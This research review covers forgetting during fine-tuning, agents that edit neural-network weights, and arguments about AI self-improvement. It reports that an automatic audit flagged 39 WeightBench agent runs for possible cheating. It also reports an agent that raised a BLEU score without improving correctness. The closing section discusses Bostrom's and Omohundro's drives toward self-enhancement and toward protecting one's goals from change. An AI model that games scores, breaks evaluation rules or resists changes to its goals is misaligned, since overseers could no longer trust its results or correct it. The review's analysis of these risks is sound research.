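A rank-32 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 262,000 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. It can still do harm, because the product BA can change every entry of W.

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen 2.5 instruction-tuned models on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text or writing headlines. For each task, they trained a separate adapter, smaller than 0.5% of the model, on 1,000 examples. The average score on six general tests fell by 9.3 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 20.9 points for the one with 14 billion. After training, the largest model scored lower than the smallest one had before training.

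The larger models also lost a greater share of their original score (31% for the largest and 19% for the smallest), whereas Harmon and colleagues found that larger released models usually forgot less. This may be because Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate in trials with a 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size. Smaller models also start closer to the score they would get by guessing, so their scores have less room to fall.

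Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning. They used the same low learning rate for both methods, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. Even so, the result shows that a method can train few parameters, as LoRA does, and still cause forgetting.

### Holding the outputs in place

Different weights can produce the same outputs, so it makes sense to penalise changes in the outputs rather than in the weights. Riemer and colleagues added the term β × KL(π ‖ π_old) to the fine-tuning loss, where π is the model being trained and π_old is the original. They also tried replay, adding one passage of ordinary web text for every new example. The table shows averages over four model sizes. The gain is in points on a measure of how closely the model's answers match reference answers.

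| Added to LoRA training | Loss on six general tests (points) | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Replay and KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Replay and KL penalty, β = 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

A weak penalty almost halved the loss without reducing performance on the new task. Removing the loss completely also removed a good part of the gain, even when the penalty was combined with replay. The penalty requires running both the original model and the new one on every example, but with LoRA the original is the new model with its adapter switched off, so it takes up no extra memory.

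For a small change Δ in the weights, Riemer and colleagues approximate the KL divergence with the Fisher information, the quantity that EWC also uses:

KL ≈ ½ (Δ · F Δ)

where F is the full Fisher matrix. A KL penalty therefore accounts for weights whose changes cancel out, which EWC's diagonal can't do, and nobody has to calculate the matrix. The two penalties differ in where they look, however. EWC measures importance on the old task, while Riemer and colleagues measured KL on the prompts of the new one.

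It is a little surprising that this protected six unrelated tests so well, because when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, even a very strong KL penalty on customers' prompts did not fully restore the lost scores. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results differ, but developers shouldn't assume that a penalty on the new task's prompts will be enough.

### Rehearsing old material

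Replay provides the missing evidence about the old tasks by mixing old material into the new training. Few developers release their training data, so Marek and colleagues asked whether a model could write its own. They minimised

L_new + λ L_replay

where L_replay is either the usual next-token error on the replayed text or the KL divergence between the old and new models on that text. If the old model wrote the text x, the two are equivalent on average:

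average of −log p_new(x) = KL(p_old ‖ p_new) + a constant

Unlike the penalty in GRPO, this form of KL rises sharply when the new model stops producing something that the old one could produce.

In a small test, a model with two million parameters learned four tasks in turn, among them adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, it lost each skill as it learned the next ones. When the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and replayed examples that the copy had written, the model kept all four skills. In the 205-million-parameter model, replaying text that the model had written protected the old abilities as well as replaying real pretraining text did.

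Their most realistic experiment taught Llama 3.2 1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced text that resembled pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial report or the start of a Python program. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on pretraining data from a different model, OLMo 3. But with ordinary next-token training on the OLMo data, the model forgot more than it did without any replay. They suggest that this was because it was learning a new kind of text on top of the new task, whereas the KL penalty only trains the model to keep its predictions.

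Riemer and colleagues found that next-token training on borrowed web text helped, so borrowed data doesn't always do harm. They found text written by the model itself too repetitive to help much, so how the text is generated may matter a good deal.

Ding and Wang made their reconstructed data by giving Llama-3-70B-Instruct the marker that opens a user's turn and letting it write 100,000 instructions. Three models, including GPT-4, each wrote three answers to every instruction and rated all nine, and the highest-rated answer went into the training data. With this data, Llama's average score was 39.2 after it learned medical questions, compared with 39.0 before training. With a single unfiltered answer from Llama itself to each instruction, the average was 38.8, matching the best of the eight public collections they tried. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the right mix of instructions.

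Marek and colleagues conclude that a model can learn without forgetting if training includes a signal about the old data and the network has room for the new. Replay also let their models train quickly at a high learning rate without the usual forgetting. However, their small, heavily trained models lacked this room and could not learn Spanish without losing English, even with the penalty.

The evidence for this conclusion is strongest in very small models. Most of the study's experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters, and only the Verilog experiment used one with more than a billion. Most also involved only one new task. Larger models should have more capacity, but commercial developers also train them on far more text. The study also estimated spare capacity from model size and pretraining error without measuring it directly.

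### Putting new knowledge in separate parts

Freezing the weights learned on earlier tasks prevents forgetting by design, because later training can't overwrite them. *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* describes progressive networks, which freeze the networks trained on earlier tasks and add a new one, called a column, for each new task. Connections from the old columns let the new one reuse what they have learned. However, the system grows with every task and needs a way to choose which column to use.

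Mixture-of-experts models also have separate parts, called experts, and a router chooses which experts handle each token. If the router sent old and new material to different experts, their updates would not interfere with each other. Riemer and colleagues caution that routers are not necessarily trained to do this, so the separation may not happen.

A memory layer, such as the table of stored vectors that EngramEdit changes, divides the network more finely, so training can change only the entries that the new material uses. But the text has to trigger the right entries, so such a table suits a fact or a name better than a skill that should affect everything the model writes.

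### Averaging the old and new weights

Model merging needs no old data and no further training. In its simplest form, an engineer averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ_merged = α θ_before + (1 − α) θ_after

Harmon and colleagues tried this and a related formula on three 7-billion-parameter models. Mixing in even a small share of the original weights made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and OpenThinker3 much worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still lost a moderate number of correct answers.

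Averaging the weights of two good networks may not produce a good network, because layers multiply one another's effects. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn leaves the input unchanged if the weights are (2, 0.5) or (0.5, 2), but their average, (1.25, 1.25), multiplies it by 1.56. The error is small when the two networks' weights are close together. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their models had drifted further apart than usual in studies of merging, and note that other researchers often merge eight or more models instead of two. Merging may still work after light fine-tuning, but it does not reliably repair the damage from heavy training.

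### Does replay protect abilities that nobody rehearsed?

A developer can rehearse only some of a model's abilities, so Cho and colleagues divided their eight tests into two groups. Four were available for replay: a broad knowledge exam, school mathematics, choosing a plausible continuation, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. The researchers left the other four out of the replay data and did not use them to choose what to replay. These covered science questions, working out what a pronoun refers to, physical common sense, and simple arithmetic problems.

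They first trained Qwen3-4B to judge the stance of Chinese texts. Accuracy on this task rose by about 28 points with every method, but the effect on the four held-out tests varied:

| Training data | Average change on held-out tests (points) |
|---|---|
| New task only | −4.3 |
| New task and one replayed task | −4.0 |
| New task and real examples of all four tasks | +0.9 |
| New task and self-generated examples of all four tasks | +1.1 |

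Rehearsing a single task hardly helped the others, but rehearsing four tasks protected abilities that were not rehearsed. The number of different tasks also mattered when the models learned medical exam questions. When they rehearsed all four tasks on examples they had generated themselves, held-out Retention was 88.7%, 93.3% and 96.0% for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Even the largest model therefore lost one in 25 of its previously correct answers. Retention was 3.0 to 4.4 points higher than with the better of the two pairs of tasks tested. Rehearsing all four tasks reduced the gain on the medical questions by at most 0.6 points.

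In these experiments, the researchers added replay on top of the new material. When the total number of examples is fixed, old examples must replace new ones. In a run with 256 examples, replacing 59 medical questions with old questions that the model had answered itself raised Retention from 94.3% to 96.5% on the three held-out tests with enough data, but cut the gain on medical questions from 1.17 points to 0.49. When the old questions had real answers instead, Retention was 96.2% and the gain was 0.98 points. These gains amount to two to six questions on a test of about 500, averaged over two runs, so the direction of the trade-off is plausible but its size is very uncertain.

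The learning rate made a much larger difference. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 examples of the Chinese task at five rates, without replay.

| Learning rate | Gain on the new task (points) | Worst change on a held-out test (points) | Held-out Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 12.0 | −0.5 | 97.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 | −2.2 | 94.7 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10.5 | −9.6 | 89.6 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 | −19.6 | 82.2 |
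| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | −2.1 | −63.2 | 32.9 |

The lowest rate was best for both the new task and the old abilities, though the gains are noisy because each is an average of only two runs. A model that only guessed would have a Retention of about 31%, because one of the four held-out tests has four options per question, two have two options, and one asks for a number. At the rate in the last row, the model had therefore lost practically everything the tests could detect, without learning the new task.

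No learning rate is safe or dangerous in general. In the separate comparison on medical questions, the same model, trained without replay on the same number of examples at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, lost only 4.4 points on the held-out tests. A developer has to find a suitable rate by trial, which requires testing the model's old abilities.

### Protection beyond the list

Each of these remedies relies on a proxy for everything the model could do before. EWC needs a sample of old data, a KL penalty needs prompts, and replay needs old text or a list of tasks. Merging and low learning rates need none of these. Their proxy is closeness to the old weights, but the distance weights move is a poor guide to damage.

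Methods that protect chosen abilities can also protect some others. Cho and colleagues' replay preserved performance on four tests that it did not include, and the KL penalty in Riemer and colleagues' experiments preserved the average score across six. But the held-out tests in Cho and colleagues' study closely resemble the rehearsed ones. Simple arithmetic problems are similar to school mathematics, and science questions are similar to parts of the knowledge exam. Neither study tested whether the model still refused harmful requests or used software tools correctly.

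When a model writes its own replay text without a list, common material still dominates the sample. If only one text in a million uses some ability, 100,000 texts will most likely contain no example of it. The KL penalty can then protect that ability only to the extent that the ability shares weights with something more common.

Asking the model what to protect has given mixed results. When Cho and colleagues described the new task to the 4-billion-parameter model and let it pick two of the four tasks to rehearse, held-out Retention was 95.7%, against 92.9% with a random pair. The smaller models did no better than chance. In another trial, a 1.7-billion-parameter model proposed additional tasks, and its accuracy then fell on the medical questions and all four held-out tests. As described earlier, the fall in arithmetic accuracy came partly from unreadable answers. There was no comparison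 run without the proposed tasks, so they may not have caused the losses.

Repeated updates are a harder test, and Cho and colleagues report only one small trial of them, in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model learned the medical questions and then the Chinese task. Afterwards, its largest drop on any held-out test was 8.8 points without replay and 12.7 with self-generated replay. With replay of real examples, all four held-out scores improved. A single run can't show that self-generated replay fails over time, but this one gives no reason to rely on it through a long series of changes.

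## What happens when AI systems change weights themselves?

An AI system can change a network's weights by writing training data for gradient descent, or by working out new values and writing them in directly. Researchers have tried both, mostly on small networks. Models that write their own training data learn new facts better, but they forget earlier ones as updates accumulate. Agents that rewrite weights have made some precise repairs, but their results vary a lot from run to run, and one agent raised its score without making the answers more correct.

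### Models that write their own training data

A self-edit is training data, or a choice of training settings, that a model generates for the purpose of updating its own weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, used RL to make models better at writing self-edits. When a model has to learn the contents of a passage, their method, SEAL, works like this:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a self-edit, such as a list of statements that follow from it.
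2. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit, using a small LoRA adapter.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program compares the results of several self-edits and trains the original model to write more like the best one.

The method has two nested loops. The inner loop (step 2) changes what the model knows about a passage, and the outer loop (all four steps) changes how the model writes self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues tried GRPO for the outer loop but found it unstable, so they fine-tuned the model on its successful self-edits instead.

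The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without the passages. The last column gives its results after it learned 200 passages in a single training run.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passages only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passages and the model's own statements, before RL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passages and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
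| Passages and the model's own statements, after RL (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passages alone hardly helped. After two rounds of RL, the model's own statements were at least as useful as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

In another experiment, Llama 3.2 1B had to solve visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Each self-edit specified how to vary the example puzzles, for instance by rotating them, and set the learning rate and the number of training passes. The test had eight puzzles with five self-edits each. Before RL, 8 of the 40 self-edits (20%) led to a correct answer, and after RL, 29 of 40 did (72.5%). Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with suitable settings, and it solved all of them with settings chosen by people.

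The researchers tested repeated updates by giving the model a series of passages, updating it after each one, and retesting it on all the earlier passages. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as self-edits accumulated, though the model did not collapse. The test covers only facts the model had recently learned, so it doesn't show what happened to older abilities such as arithmetic.

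The decline is unsurprising because the reward depends only on questions about the new passage. A self-edit that teaches the passage gets the same reward whether it erases ten others or none. Zweiger and colleagues did not try to prevent forgetting in this experiment. They suggest penalising losses on earlier tasks in the reward or confining updates to the null space. Replay would be another option.

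A penalty of this kind would add to the method's computing time, because every copy of the model would also have to be tested on earlier material. Training and testing a copy already takes 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit, so 50 passages with five self-edits each take two to three hours if the program handles them one at a time.

### Letting the model choose how to learn

In SEAL, people decide what form a self-edit takes, for example by telling the model to list implications. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let the model write these instructions, called templates. In each round, Qwen3-8B proposed five templates, each with its own training settings. It filled in every template three times for each of 50 passages, which gave 750 self-edits. A program trained a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, and the researchers used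 the results to train the model to propose better templates.

They compared these templates with two that people had written for SEAL. When the model had no record of earlier attempts, its templates did about as well as the human template that asks for implications. In a second version, the model could see the two best and two worst templates so far, and its accuracy peaked at 45.1%. That was better than with the implications template but below the 50.3% it reached with the other human template, which asks for rewritten versions of the passage.

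The model also soon stopped exploring, and its templates grew more alike. Seeing earlier templates made it more robust in the short term but could speed up this convergence. Reasoning RL can narrow a model's range of solutions in a similar way. Cheong and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty explicitly.

The study used only one round of self-improvement for each passage, applied every self-edit to a fresh copy of the model, and scored each copy only on questions about that passage. The scores are evidence about learning but not about collateral damage, because a copy could improve on those questions while losing other abilities.

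### Agents that rewrite weights directly

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues introduced weight-space programming in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They showed that general-purpose language models can read another network's weights, repair a faulty network, and write a working one from scratch, all without gradient descent.

*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these repairs. The small model Qwen3.5-0.8B often got stuck repeating itself while working on mathematics problems. A leading language model examined its weights, found the cause, and changed 64 columns in each of two feed-forward matrices, a total of 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. To check the model beyond mathematics, Takehi and colleagues ran IFEval, which tests whether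 a model follows instructions.

The edit probably helped by removing an obstacle that had kept the model from using mathematics it already knew, since such a small change is unlikely to have taught it much. In a similar way, a few worked examples can bring back an ability that fine-tuning has hidden. Koltcov and colleagues point out that the experiment didn't compare the edit with random edits of the same size. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the particular change the agent found and how much any disturbance that broke the loop would have produced.

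These agents also get more feedback than the usual description suggests. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the agent works in a Python session with no internet access and has a budget of 50 "forward passes". Each pass can produce up to 512 complete answers to practice problems, from either the original model or an edited one. The agent can therefore see the results of up to 25,600 attempts, which allows a lot of trial and error.

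*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a replication of the repair in which Claude was the editor. Like the original experiment, it used only one run at each budget (10, 25 and 50 passes), so chance differences between runs could easily look like an effect of the budget.

### A benchmark that penalises damage

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, built a set of 42 tasks to find out how reliably agents can do this. The tasks fall into five tracks:

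- In the reading track, the agent works out what a network does from its weights alone, such as which game it learned to play.
- In the repair track, it fixes a fault in a network, such as endless repetition or a habit of flattering users.
- In the feasibility track, it has to recognise which requested edits are impossible. Some tasks require knowledge that the network never had, while others are only difficult.
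- In the writing track, it starts from weights that are all zero and writes a network that can play a game such as Breakout.
- In the compression track, it makes a network smaller without any sample data.

The networks range from about 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The score for each task is

S = G × e^(−αD) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

G is the gain, which for repairs is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved. D is the collateral damage, the drop in performance on other tests. The last two factors are minor penalties for the size of the edit, u, and the computation used, c, each as a fraction of what the task allows. The constant α is 2.23, so a 10% drop on the other tests lowers the score by a fifth.

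Suppose an edit achieves a gain of 0.9 but causes a 30% drop elsewhere. Before the minor penalties, it scores

0.9 × e^(−2.23 × 0.3) = 0.9 × 0.51 ≈ 0.46

If the agent also used its full allowances for edit size and computation, the score would fall to 0.37. Before these minor penalties, an edit with a gain of only 0.46 and no damage would also score 0.46. A user would hardly consider the two edits equally good, so anyone interested in collateral damage has to look at D separately.

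The table shows the average scores. GPT-6.1-sol did not attempt four of the repair tasks, so its repair score covers only nine.

| Track (number of tasks) | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (10) | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Repair (13) | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 |
| Feasibility (5) | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
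| Writing (6) | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
| Compression (8) | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| Average of the tracks, all 42 tasks | 0.402 | 0.466 | 0.535 | 0.215 | – |
| Average of the tracks, 38 shared tasks | 0.428 | 0.491 | 0.546 | 0.232 | 0.568 |

The best agents did well at reading small networks and writing new ones. Writing starts from a network of zeros, which has no abilities to damage. Marasini and colleagues conclude that agents largely failed at repair, which requires fixing one behaviour without collateral damage to the rest.

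The four repair tasks that GPT-6.1-sol skipped involve reasoning loops, the same kind of fault that Takehi and colleagues' agent repaired. Only Opus and Sonnet scored above zero on any of them, Opus on three and Sonnet on one. Calculating from the two averages, Opus's mean on these four tasks is about 0.28. The same calculation gives about 0.46 for Opus and 0.51 for Sonnet on the other nine repair tasks, so Opus's lead over Sonnet in this track comes entirely from the loop tasks.

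In the feasibility track, the three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task, about what random guessing would give. They evidently couldn't tell from the weights whether a skill was blocked or missing. An agent that can't tell the difference may keep editing a network to get an improvement that no edit can produce, and each attempt risks damage.

These results are preliminary. The researchers tested each task at one difficulty level and with one random seed, and ran it only twice for each Claude model and once for each other model. Each task has a reference solution to show that it can be solved, but half of these solutions use help that the agents don't get, such as gradient descent, so some tasks may be much harder for the agents than they appear.

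An automatic audit also set aside 39 of the 312 runs for possible rule-breaking, including 11 by Opus and 13 by DeepSeek. Each scored zero, and nobody had reviewed them when the paper came out, so Marasini and colleagues call all their scores lower bounds. When they tested the audit, it flagged 28 of 29 scripts written to cheat and none of 30 honest ones, which suggests many of the flagged runs did break a rule. But real agents write more varied code than test scripts, so false alarms are possible.

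### A repair with few side effects

Agents did much better on a model from particle physics, according to *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, 2026). OmniLearned classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions. At the setting the researchers chose, its smallest version recognised 80% of the jets from W bosons. Adding one photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum should make almost no difference, but it lowered this to 54%.

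The researchers traced the flaw to the training data. One dataset included neutral particles too faint to appear in another, so the model had learned to treat a faint particle as a sign of which dataset a jet came from. A simple rule that removes these particles before the jet enters the network nearly eliminates the flaw. The researchers used the predictions made with this rule as targets, which a repaired network should reproduce without it.

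They then had agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 repair the network with at most 50 queries each. Each query returned the model's predictions, its internal activations or the score of a proposed edit. The table compares the agents' repair with two other methods. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into recognisable features, which an engineer can remove. A perfect repair would reduce the remaining flaw to 0 and keep the response to real physical changes at 1, its value in the original model.

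| Method | Remaining flaw | Response to real physical changes | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| Removing features found with a sparse autoencoder | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Agent | 0.05 | 1.01 | 10,122 |

All three methods brought recognition back to 78% or 79% and left accuracy on ordinary jets almost unchanged. The agents' edits disturbed the model's other responses least and also carried over to tasks the agents had not worked on. Before the repairs, the faint photon shifted the jet mass estimated by a new part of the network by 10.6 GeV. The agents' repair reduced that shift to 1.1 GeV, but fine-tuning reduced it only to 5.0 GeV.

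The agents did much better with an exact statement of the right behaviour than with only a description of the flaw. Agents that were told only that a very faint neutral particle changes the classification left a median error of 0.33, where 1 is the original model's distance from the target predictions. The error was 0.12 for agents that weren't told what the flaw was but could look up the target predictions for any jet, and 0.08 for agents that were told the flaw, its cause and the rule for removing the particles.

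Most agents built a small detector for faint neutral particles early in the network and hid those particles from later steps. This may explain the small side effects, because a detector that does not activate on ordinary jets leaves their processing unchanged. This approach works only if the network represents the fault separately from everything it does well. Facts about a single person are much harder to separate because their keys are nearly identical.

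None of the edits acted mainly on the attention head that the researchers had identified as the main source of the flaw. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit can succeed outside the location identified by tracing.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues consider variation between runs the method's weak point. Runs with the same prompt differed by up to a factor of three in remaining error and changed between 142 and about 10,000 weights. They conclude that one run is not enough to trust the method. The networks were also small, with 3 million to 400 million weights, and edits to the largest one changed up to 400,000 weights.

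### Training networks to be easier to edit

In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) asked whether training can prepare a network for this kind of repair. Five language models made more than 2,600 attempts to edit image classifiers, for example to move one species of bird to another class. The researchers scored each edit for success and side effects on images the language model had not used.

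In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 5.5 edited the last layer more than 90% of the time, usually by adding a rank-one change. The researchers therefore rehearsed such edits while training the classifier. At each step, a program makes a temporary edit to the last layer, then measures how well the edit works on new images of the same kind and how far it moves predictions on unrelated images, using KL divergence. Gradient descent then adjusts the whole network so that future edits will succeed with less effect on unrelated predictions, and the program discards the temporary edit.

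In four of the nine settings, ordinary networks were already easy to edit, and special training added little on average. It helped more in the hard cases. When the agents had to correct a confusion between two classes in one dataset, the training raised the net score from 0.46 to 0.79 with GPT-6 Astra as the editor and from 0.44 to 0.74 with Opus. Collateral damage therefore depends partly on the network, not just on the editor's skill. But Ropinski and Kranz knew what kinds of edit to train for, and their classifiers do far fewer things than a language model.

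### A higher score for the same mathematics

Koltcov and colleagues gave a language model with 1.5 billion weights to an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and told the agent to raise the model's score on differential equations. The score was BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's text matches a reference, so a correct solution can score low if it uses different notation. For example, the reference answers use `C_{1}` for a constant that the model usually wrote as `C_1`.

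The table shows three separate runs on the 50 problems of each type that the agent could use to score its edits. The researchers checked whether the solutions were mathematically correct but did not give the agent the results.

| Edit | Weights changed | BLEU, second-order equations | BLEU, polynomial equations | Correct, second-order (%) | Correct, polynomial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.461 | 0.363 | 88 | 92 |
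| Run 1 | 98,304 | 0.590 | 0.589 | 80 | 92 |
| Run 2 | 3,072 | 0.571 | 0.886 | 84 | 100 |
| Run 3 | 130,335 | 0.551 | 0.884 | 84 | 96 |
| Random changes | 98,304 | 0.463–0.468 | 0.361–0.364 | 82–86 | 92 |

BLEU rose in every run, but the edited models solved second-order equations only about as often as the original. They had learned to write in the style of the reference answers. On one set of problems that the agent had not seen, the edited models solved 76% to 83% of these equations, compared with 81% for the original. On a second unseen set, they solved 80% to 85%, compared with 83% to 84%.

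The agent was told to raise BLEU, so it did not cheat by doing so. It had also found a real effect, since random changes of the same size did almost nothing and asking the model to use the reference notation didn't work either. The problem was the choice of score, which the agent could optimise very effectively.

The same study includes cases where the score did not reflect real damage. In one experiment, the agent could remove a layer of the model and then repair the rest. After it removed one layer, the model still solved 98% of the polynomial equations. One repair, which fitted the model to the reference answers, raised polynomial BLEU far above the original level, but the model then solved only 60% of the polynomial equations. The agent rejected this repair because BLEU fell on the second-order equations. If it had been working only on polynomials, the damaged model would have had the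 better score.

In another experiment, the agent deleted as many feed-forward neurons as it could without lowering BLEU by more than 0.01. One run deleted 22% of them within this limit, but the share of correct second-order solutions fell from 88% to 72%. A rule against side effects therefore doesn't prevent damage that the chosen score doesn't measure.

When the score measured the desired ability directly, the agent's edits produced real improvements. The model could hardly sort online comments by emotion before the edits, scoring 0.100 out of a possible 1. Afterward, it scored 0.396 to 0.451 on comments the agent had not seen.

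### Does the agent need to be a language model?

Koltcov and colleagues also tried the emotion repair with ridge regression, a standard statistical method, in place of the agent. They used it to calculate new values for the weights that the agent had chosen to change in one of its runs. The resulting model scored 0.424, within the range of scores from the agent's own edits. The agent had therefore contributed more by choosing which weights to change than by setting their new values. But the test doesn't show that a standard procedure could have chosen those weights, because the regression relied on the agent's choice.

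*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) replaces the agent with a fixed program. The program looks for abnormal weights, examines the network's activations, and picks a repair from a small set of calculations. It keeps the repair only if performance on the target improves and performance on a separate sample of old material stays within a set limit. Otherwise, it restores the original weights.

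Yao compared this program with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 18 hidden faults in an image network. Both could use the same repair tools. The program chose the right repair in 15 cases and the language model in 6. The language model handled unusually large weights well but missed the damage from pruning and from a change in the type of image.

The comparison favours the program because Yao designed both its rules and the faults. The program also failed on all three hidden backdoors, a type of fault its routine had no repair for. The language model was much weaker than the leading agents, so a fixed program might not beat a leading agent. Still, the result shows that an agent may be unnecessary when engineers know what kinds of fault to expect.

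Yao also repaired the reasoning loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B without an agent, which raised its accuracy on MATH-500 mathematics problems from 9.6% to 29.6%. This test used only 125 problems and tightly limited the length of answers, so the gain isn't directly comparable with the one Takehi and colleagues reported.

Yao's other experiments show how easily a small repair of this type can do harm. One method makes a reasoning model stop reasoning sooner by changing the weights that set the probability of its end-of-reasoning marker. The edit avoids directions the model uses in normal reasoning and corrects for how strongly the model's activations vary in each direction. When Yao left out both precautions in an 8-billion-parameter model, every answer got stuck in a loop and accuracy fell to zero.

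In another model, the marker consists of three ordinary tokens that also occur elsewhere. Changing the probability of the first token raised the model's MATH-500 score by 7.2 points but worsened its answers to school mathematics and programming problems. The check on old material detected this, and the program left the model unchanged. In both cases, small edits needed safeguards against side effects, whether a language model or a fixed procedure had designed the edits.

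Language models may also have only a shallow understanding of the weights they read. Yao cites an audit by Ahmed, which found that language models examining small image networks rely largely on arithmetic with the outermost layers and on what they remember about common datasets. This may be enough to identify a small network, but it is little evidence that an agent can foresee the side effects of editing a large one.

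An agent can also put its own knowledge into the model it edits. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), agents receive sixteen examples of a task and must make a model perform it without examples in the prompt. The paper reports results as good as fine-tuning's, but attributes some of its findings partly to what the agents already knew. An agent that knows more than the model it edits can supply some of what that model lacks. A model editing itself would not have this advantage.

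### A model that edited itself

Nearly all these agents edited other networks, usually much smaller ones. A bad edit damaged only the target, so the editor could still compare versions and undo the edit. SEAL does change the model that writes the self-edits, but gradient descent calculates the new weights.

The exception is *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). An open model with 27 billion weights diagnosed one of its own failures and rewrote some of its weights without gradient descent. In a comparison the researchers specified in advance, the edited model was 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen while editing. On one of those problems, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times and never answered.

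The net improvement is about 32 correct answers, but some previously correct answers could have become wrong. Yao also counts five of the paper's eight sessions as withdrawn, which suggests that successful self-repair was far from routine. The repeated sentence resembles the fault in Qwen3.5-0.8B, where an edit let the model use an ability it already had. Such a repair is probably much easier than adding a new ability without changing the others.

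## What does this imply for an AI that would improve itself?

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that a capable system will try to improve itself, whatever its goal is. Collateral damage gives such a system a reason for caution, because changing its weights could make it lose abilities or alter its goals. This reason is strongest when the system changes its existing weights, and hardly applies when it improves the code and tools around a model.

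### Why an AI might improve itself, and why carefully

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. It could change its own software or hardware to do so. A chess program that finds a faster algorithm will play better in every later game, so Omohundro expects almost any sufficiently powerful system to look for such changes.

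A change that subtly altered the system's goals would last just as long, and the system would behave badly by its present standards for the rest of its existence. For example, a modification might turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them. Omohundro therefore expects these systems to "deliberate quite carefully before self-modifying". He thinks they will first study themselves in detail and write out their goals explicitly, so that later versions can preserve them.

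In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) similarly argues that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. These include cognitive enhancement and "goal-content integrity", which means preventing changes to one's final goals. For example, an agent whose final goal is to make paper clips will probably make fewer of them if that goal changes.

Bostrom allows exceptions to both. Becoming more intelligent takes time and computing power, so an agent with reliable expert advice may not need to do it. An agent might also change a final goal to make its promises credible, or drop part of a goal if storing that part takes too many resources. He thinks the incentive for enhancement is strongest when an agent with open-ended goals could become the first superintelligence and shape the future. He also warns that the goals of a digital mind copied from a human brain could "easily become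 corrupted" during enhancement.

Neither text explains how an agent could take this care if its abilities and goals were spread across billions of weights.

### The argument from collateral damage

For an agent that runs on a neural network, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent's abilities and goals depend on weights that also do other work.
2. The agent does not know everything that a change to those weights will affect.
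3. Its tests cover only part of what it needs to keep.
4. Therefore, a change that raises a measured ability may lower something else the agent values, without the agent noticing.

Different abilities in a network are known to share weights. Using the editing method ROME to change one fact about a person disturbs other facts about that person, and training on a narrow task often lowers scores on unrelated ones. The amount of sharing varies, though, and agents repaired the particle-physics model with few side effects.

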